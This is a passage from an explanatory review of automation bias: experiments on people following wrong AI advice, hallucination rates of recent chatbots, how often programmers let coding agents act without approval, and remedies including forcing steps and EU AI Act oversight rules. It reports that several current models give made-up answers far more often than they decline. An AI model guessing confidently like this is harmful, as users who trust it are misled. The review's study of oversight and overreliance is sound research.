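Under the payment rule, answering was sensible for people who believed the AI. Gains and losses were equal, so it paid to answer whenever the chance of being right was above 50 percent. These people were about 74 percent confident, but they greatly overestimated their chance of being right. If the accuracy figures are shares of all six questions, paid participants in Study 3 lost an average of about 36 cents each with AI, compared with 3 cents without it.

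### What a test with only wrong answers can show

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's deference can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that the questions had been selected to produce wrong answers. They saw ordinary film trivia and an unnamed AI, and many people would expect an AI to be good at such questions. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but often answered the others correctly.

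The fall in "I don't know" answers is therefore weak evidence of overtrust by itself. A person who has read an answer from a source they consider fairly reliable has a reason to stop saying "I don't know". If the AI had been right 90 percent of the time, the same fall would have been an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually correct.

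The fall in accuracy is better evidence of harm. Across the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, people got 27.5 percent of the questions right without AI and 9.2 percent with it, so the AI's answers must have replaced many right ones. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people gave up answers they knew or could have reached. Some probably did, but people without AI were not at all confident, and a few questions asked for a colour, which a person can guess. The researchers didn't record people's answers before showing them the AI's advice, so we can't tell whether someone changed their mind or never tried to remember the film.

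The paper contrasts these results with research on human advisers, where people typically move only about a third of the way towards the advice. That research is mainly about numerical estimates, which let people settle on a figure between their own and the adviser's. No such compromise is possible when the choice is between a red uniform and a green one. Many participants also seem to have had no firm answer of their own. The students Jones and colleagues tested were also much more likely to follow a chatbot with a bad record when they were unsure of their own answer.

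The researchers counted blanks and random typing as "I don't know," which may also have inflated the effect. A participant who just wanted to finish a survey paying 30 pence would be counted as suspending judgment, but with AI available, the same person could copy its answer with hardly any more effort. This can't explain the harm among paid participants, who had a reason to leave an answer blank.

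It is also unclear how much people believed the answers because they came from an AI. No one in the experiments saw the same wrong answers from a film website or another person. If people had believed those just as often, the result would show that they tend to believe what they read on a subject they know little about, whether or not it comes from an AI.

### Cognitive surrender

A fairer test of overtrust would mix good advice with bad and use questions that people can work out for themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in three experiments, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They analysed the experiments together with a small additional sample, for a total of 1,372 people. They call their finding "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of forming their own.

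Participants solved seven problems that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Some participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For each problem, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale.

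In Study 1, with 359 people, those who had access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems. On those problems, they followed its answer 93 percent of the time when it was right and 80 percent when it was wrong.

| Share of problems solved | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
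| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often reach the tempting wrong answer on their own. In Study 1, people without AI got 54 percent of the problems wrong. Bad advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points overall. People consulted the chatbot on roughly half of the problems. If the whole drop came from those problems, bad advice led people to a wrong answer on about 27 percent of them when they would otherwise have been right.

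In Study 1, people with the chatbot solved about 51 percent of the problems, compared with 46 percent without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. If people responded the same way to a more or less accurate chatbot, access to it would raise their average score whenever it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better source can be the best choice.

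People's confidence did not match the quality of the advice. In Study 1, it averaged 77 percent with the chatbot and 65 percent without it, and people who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. In Study 3, where people rated each answer separately, they were about equally confident after good and bad advice. This is firmer evidence of poor calibration than the film experiments provide, because people could have found the errors with some arithmetic.

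In Study 2, with 485 people, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but did not reliably change how well people distinguished good advice from bad. Without the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 80 percent of the problems when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. With the limit, the figures were 71 and 12 percent.

The 450 people in Study 3 either worked as before or received immediate feedback, plus 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. Payment and feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20 to 42 percent. People also followed slightly more of the good advice, so they had not simply become more suspicious. This is the paper's best evidence that a lack of scrutiny caused some of the errors, because people evidently could tell good advice from bad more often when they had a reason to try.

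But payment and feedback did not reduce the harm from bad advice compared with working alone. Accuracy without AI rose by about 22 points and accuracy with bad advice by about 15, so the gap grew from 12 to 19 points, though this increase could easily be due to chance.

Cognitive surrender has the same weakness as complacency when researchers infer it only from wrong answers. Someone who follows the chatbot may have considered its rationale and found it convincing, particularly when it supports an answer they were already inclined to give. Participants who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow bad advice, but they rated their trust after the task, when they had just relied on the chatbot or ignored it.

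Nobody appears to have published a direct replication yet. The film experiments support the broad pattern. Accuracy was lower and confidence was higher after wrong advice, and incentives partly helped. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether a chatbot's humanlike manner causes the effect. Showing the same answers in a plain box would help test this.

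*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained, and interpreted this as cognitive surrender on a large scale. It argued that calculators and search engines saved time without this loss because students still did the reasoning. Learning less is harmful, but it doesn't require overtrust. A student who copies a correct answer to finish homework early may have judged the chatbot's accuracy well.

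### How often current models guess

Whether people trust chatbots too much depends on how often chatbots are right and whether they admit when they don't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of both in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. They reported that when the test launched, all but three models were more likely to give a made-up answer than a correct one.

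Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of the questions it does not answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer, rather than declining or answering partially. A rate of 50 percent therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October results for three of the models below, and the current results page gives those for Claude Fable 5.2. The figures marked "about" were calculated from the published scores. The last column excludes partial answers.

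| Model | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 13% |

The most knowledgeable model's answers are not the safest to accept. Claude Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon, but each answer it gives is about three times as likely to be wrong. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

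These rates can change faster than users can learn them. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51 percent on the older version of the test, down from 92 percent for its predecessor. Two months later, the next Astra model's rate was 59 percent on the new version. The rate can also vary with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11 percent at high reasoning effort and 4 percent at medium, and a person who switches between the two may not know that the rate changes along with the speed.

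The test is harder than most everyday use, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for the models. It also focuses on knowledge stored in the model, so a chatbot that searches the web may do better. The last column is therefore a poor estimate of how often a typical user gets a wrong answer.

Still, the average confidence of 76 out of 100 in the film experiments would be close to correct for Claude Opus 5.5's answers on this test, about 79 percent of which are right. It was far too high for the six film questions and the model used in those experiments, but it might have been reasonable for a current chatbot on other difficult questions. Lee and See would describe this mainly as a failure of specificity, because people did not adjust their trust to a type of question on which the AI was weak, though they had no obvious way of knowing about the weakness.

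The film experiments also apply mainly to models that guess when they don't know the answer. If the model had declined nearly all such questions, most participants would have had no wrong answer to copy.

### Agents that work without review

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs, so people have to decide how much of its work to review. The best 2026 data on this come from a study that the AI company Anthropic published in February about its programming agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. New users have all actions approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* puts the figure at more than 40 percent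 among people with at least 750 sessions.

The agent's longest stretches of work without stopping also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Such long stretches were rare, and the typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across releases of new models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause.

Anthropic describes "a steady accumulation of trust" in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reproduced by The Greek Courier, but adds that some users may just be changing the settings to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group. Those who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it much earlier, so the rate could rise even if no individual became more trusting.

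People with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent at a rate of 5 percent, while more experienced users did so at around 9 percent. According to Anthropic's summary, included in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, users stop reviewing each action and intervene only when needed. The higher interruption rate is some evidence against simple complacency, because people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt.

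But interruptions could rise without people becoming more watchful. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while a user with automatic approval has to interrupt. Some of the increase may therefore be interruptions replacing refusals. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, where it needs more correction.

Users who approve each action may not be reviewing it carefully either. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. That figure could come from perfect supervision, if 7 percent of the requests were bad and users refused exactly those, or from users who clicked "yes" without reading and occasionally refused a harmless request. A programmer who lets the agent finish and then tests the result might catch more errors than one who approves a hundred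 small steps.

Programmers have better opportunities to learn how reliable an agent is than people asking a chatbot about obscure films, because code often fails visibly when it runs. But a security flaw can stay hidden for months, and a deleted file may not matter until somebody needs it. A user who has seen no serious failure in 750 sessions can be 95 percent confident only that such failures happen less than once in 250 sessions. That also assumes the user would have noticed a failure and that the agent did not change during those sessions.

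Anthropic argues that users give its models less freedom than the models could handle, a conclusion in which it has a commercial interest. It bases this partly on an estimate by the research group METR that Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50 percent success rate. That success rate does not justify leaving such work unchecked.

Reviewing an agent's work less is overtrust only if the additional errors that get through do more damage than the time saved is worth. Anthropic's usage figures don't measure those errors. To measure them, researchers would have to plant faults in an agent's work and compare how many of the faults people catch when they approve each step and when they don't, much as Parasuraman and colleagues did with automation failures in 1993.

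## Measures against overtrust and how well they work

Taking a machine away stops people from following its mistakes, but they also lose its correct answers. A fair test of any milder remedy therefore counts how often people reject good advice as well as bad. The early experiments mostly counted rejections of bad advice.

### Taking the task back for ten minutes

Bainbridge recommended that operators control a process by hand for a short time each shift. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a version of this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. People tracked a target and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. In one group, everyone took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had caught too few of the automation's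 failures did so. The control groups left the engine monitoring to the automation throughout.

All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the automation resumed, both groups that had done the task manually caught significantly more.

It is not clear why the turn helped. Operators may have got back into the habit of looking at the engine display, or they may have taken the change as a sign that the experimenters cared about this task. The second effect would probably wear off sooner. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the turn, so it can't show how often operators would need another turn.

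Ten minutes of manual work does little harm when the operator has time for it, but it could be dangerous during an emergency, so somebody has to decide when to hand the task back to the operator. A higher detection rate also doesn't show whether people began to interfere when the automation was working properly.

### Answering for the result

In a 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make some pilots more careful by holding them accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of which group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This may be because conscientious pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check their work.

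Accountability did reduce errors among the students whom Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested in 2000. The airline pilots may have had less room to improve because they already answer for mistakes at work, whereas students earning course credit have little reason to monitor a gauge carefully.

The effect of accountability also depends on what people are accountable for. Someone accountable for accuracy has a reason to avoid both rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice. A doctor worried about a malpractice suit may accept advice she doubts. If an employer punishes staff only for missing a machine's errors, they have a reason to reject too much of its advice.

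### A second pair of eyes

Skitka's report to NASA describes a test of whether a second person reduces overtrust, in which students worked alone or in pairs. In the version that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

The second student saw the same screen and advice, so both students could make the same mistake. Each could also assume the other was checking. A second person should help more if they judge the evidence before seeing the machine's answer, as the two radiologists did in the ScreenTrustCAD study, but the employer still pays two people to make each decision.

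### Failures in training

One measure against overtrust is to let people experience a machine's mistakes before they rely on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Everyone learned that the aid could be wrong, and half also experienced some of its failures during training.

Bahner and colleagues measured checking directly, by recording how much of the relevant information people looked up before accepting a diagnosis, rather than inferring it from the outcome. People who had met failures in training checked more, but still not enough. Those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked less. The experiment is stronger evidence that the training increased checking than that it prevented wrong decisions.

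Training can let operators experience failures that they might wait years to see in ordinary work with a reliable machine. But seeing three failures in an afternoon gives a misleading idea of a machine that fails once a year. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that seeing errors can put people off a good machine.

Telling people the failure rate is easier, but it can increase reliance. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of an aid that helped people identify targets in combat. People who knew how reliable the aid was trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not. This is an improvement if they had been ignoring a good aid. Some early training programmes also aimed to increase reliance, after accidents in which operators disregarded correct information from their control systems.

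### Thinking before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with a simulated AI.

The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. In each set of 12 questions, the AI misidentified the ingredient three times. Some people saw its advice and an explanation immediately. The rest either answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

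Buçinca and colleagues mainly compared the three steps, as a group, with showing the advice immediately. The steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the results don't show that answering first is better than waiting or clicking. The figures below are for picking the ingredient. The third row is a rough calculation from the first two rows and the AI's known error rate.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with a forcing step |
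|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps clearly helped when the AI was wrong, although people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people gained about 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong but apparently lost about 5 points on the three-quarters where it was right. The steps seem to have made people somewhat more sceptical of all the advice, and only partly better at telling good advice from bad.

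By the same rough calculation, a forcing step would raise the total only if the AI was wrong more than about 21 percent of the time. With a more accurate AI, the step would do more harm than good unless accepting a bad answer was worse than rejecting a good one. The true loss could be zero rather than the estimated 5 points, so the threshold could be much lower. Still, a designer who looked only at the second row of the table would think the step worked far better than it did.

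The steps also made the system less pleasant to use, but by less than people often assume. Users rated it significantly more complex, at 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 when it gave its advice immediately. They trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it, but neither difference was significant. They did not find the task harder.

The drop in trust and liking was significant among people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy mental effort. These people also benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the steps raised their share of fully correct answers (ingredient and replacement) from 2 to 11 percent, compared with a nonsignificant rise from 3 to 6 percent for everyone else. Forcing steps may therefore be least effective for the people who most need prompting to think.

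### Showing the machine's confidence

Ideally, people would doubt the machine only when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose an aid gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and marks 20 answers as uncertain, including 8 of the wrong ones. Someone who checks only the marked answers can catch up to 8 errors, while someone who checks 20 at random would find about 2. The marks also give people no new reason to doubt the other 80 answers. This works only if the machine's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

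In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, some people saw the simulated AI's confidence as a percentage when it was uncertain. They did no better than people who saw only the advice and explanation. In 2020 Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability from case to case. The scores did not make people's decisions more accurate, perhaps because people who rightly doubted an answer did not have a better one.

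*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people trusted and relied on AI systems more when the systems sounded confident. If a chatbot often guesses, this is a reason to make its wording less confident before adding a confidence display.

### Tests with language models

People who use current AI systems often have to judge a long plan or draft rather than a single recommendation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing steps on such work and measured both over- and underreliance. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft for each task. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, which carried over into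 the draft.

Before giving feedback on the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan. A second group considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and 60 people did neither. Ghosh and colleagues then checked whether participants identified the mistakes in their feedback and whether they wrongly rejected sound drafts.

The questions about assumptions led to significantly less overreliance than the questions about changing a step, and the abstract presents them as the most effective way to reduce it. But with either set of questions, overreliance was not significantly different from what it was with no extra step, which is the comparison a designer needs first. People who answered the questions about assumptions also rejected the fewest sound drafts, though those differences were not significant either.

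A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the simple comparison. The adjusted odds of accurate feedback after the questions about assumptions were less than half the odds without them. However, the analysis also implies that people did better on the flawed drafts, when they actually did worse. The most likely explanation is that the analysis calculated the odds of a mistake, but the text describes them as the odds of a correct answer. If so, the analysis supports the questions about assumptions. Until someone settles this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

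Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. The steps were especially ineffective for people with a low need for cognition, much as in the meal experiment. The paper also cites five experiments with 731 people in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone.

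Ibrahim and colleagues suggest extra clicks and disclaimers to slow people down before they rely on an AI's output. But in an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An extra click before accepting an answer may therefore help, but an extra form before rejecting one would make things worse, and many workplaces require a written reason only from people who overrule the computer.

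A remedy can also reduce reliance without making it more appropriate. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* tested telling people what values an AI might have. This avoids interrupting their work, and a writer may well want to know if an assistant favours one side of an argument. But a writer who accepts fewer suggestions may be rejecting good sentences along with slanted ones.

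The people in these tests may not resemble those who will use the remedies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. In all four studies without it, experts did tasks from their own field, while in five of the nine with it, paid online workers judged matters in which they had no stake. The experiments with radiologists and pathologists show that experts can also be biased. But a forcing step that helps hurried online workers may only slow down professionals who were already checking.

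### Cameras that watch the driver

A forcing step wouldn't work in a moving car, because the driver can't stop to answer a question. Liu and Hiraoka propose combining a system that estimates how much the driver trusts the automation with one that predicts whether the automation can handle the road ahead. For example, when the car in front slows down, a camera could check whether the driver's foot moves towards the brake. The car could then warn drivers who expect too much of the automation, but not those who have good reason to relax. Liu and Hiraoka have not tested this design on drivers.

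Production cars mainly monitor where drivers look or whether they hold the wheel. These systems change behaviour, but not always as their designers intend. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, reported on 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. The drivers learned to respond to the car's reminders before they escalated, but spent more of their time on things other than driving. The reminders relied on a steering-wheel sensor, which is easier to satisfy than a camera.

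Cameras can also mistake a distracted driver for an attentive one, as in the San Antonio crash. A stricter camera would catch more inattention but also wrongly warn more drivers who were watching the road, some of whom would turn the automation off. Whether that is a loss depends on how much safer the automation makes an attentive driver.

Liu and Hiraoka's model of driving assumes that people adjust how they drive to keep the risk they perceive at a level they accept. A driver who believes the camera will always alert them in time might therefore look away more. Because crashes are rare, showing that cameras prevent them would require comparing similar drivers with and without cameras over a great many miles.

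### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that banks use to assess credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, the companies that supply these systems, must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on it too much.

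These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

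One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. Companies therefore have little official guidance on how to make people aware of automation bias.

### Whether a warning is enough

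Making people aware of automation bias has not reliably prevented the errors it causes. In their experiment with pairs, Skitka and colleagues trained some students about the bias. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because trained students could question a wrong instruction but had no cue when an instruction was missing. In 2001, Mosier and others found that similar training had no effect on professional aircrews, and neither did on-screen reminders to verify the automation.

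General warnings that a machine can make mistakes have not worked much better. The students in Skitka's first experiment received such a warning but still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. Bahner and colleagues' trainees checked more after experiencing failures than after only hearing about them. If limited attention causes much of the problem, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue, an overseer with 200 cases to review in a morning may know about the bias and still not have time to act on it.

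In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) fear that providers will treat Article 14 as a duty to issue a notice. They argue that because the article requires oversight to be effective, providers should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely. But the organisation that uses the system controls many of the causes, such as workload, training and staffing. The Act requires that organisation to choose competent overseers and support them, but this requirement does not mention automation bias.

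Laux and Ruschemeier also see a risk of overcorrection. Article 14 mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but not the tendency to reject it too often. A provider that wants to avoid blame could design its system to make overseers suspicious, and the extra human errors would harm people whose loan or asylum applications depend on the decision. They think the law may tolerate this to keep decisions in human hands. That choice is defensible, but the number of added errors depends on how accurate the overseers are without the machine.

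Enforcement will be difficult because one wrong decision seldom proves automation bias. An overseer who approved a bad recommendation may have weighed it carefully. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look for patterns such as decisions made too quickly for anyone to have read the file. Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men. This fails a common statistical test of fairness, which requires the lower rate to be at least 80 percent of the higher, but an overseer might still judge the process fair.

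For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 specifically requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The student pairs did no better than individuals, which is a reason for caution, although they worked together and these people must check separately. The checks would be more independent if neither person knew which face the system had picked. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national law can waive the second check if it considers it disproportionate.
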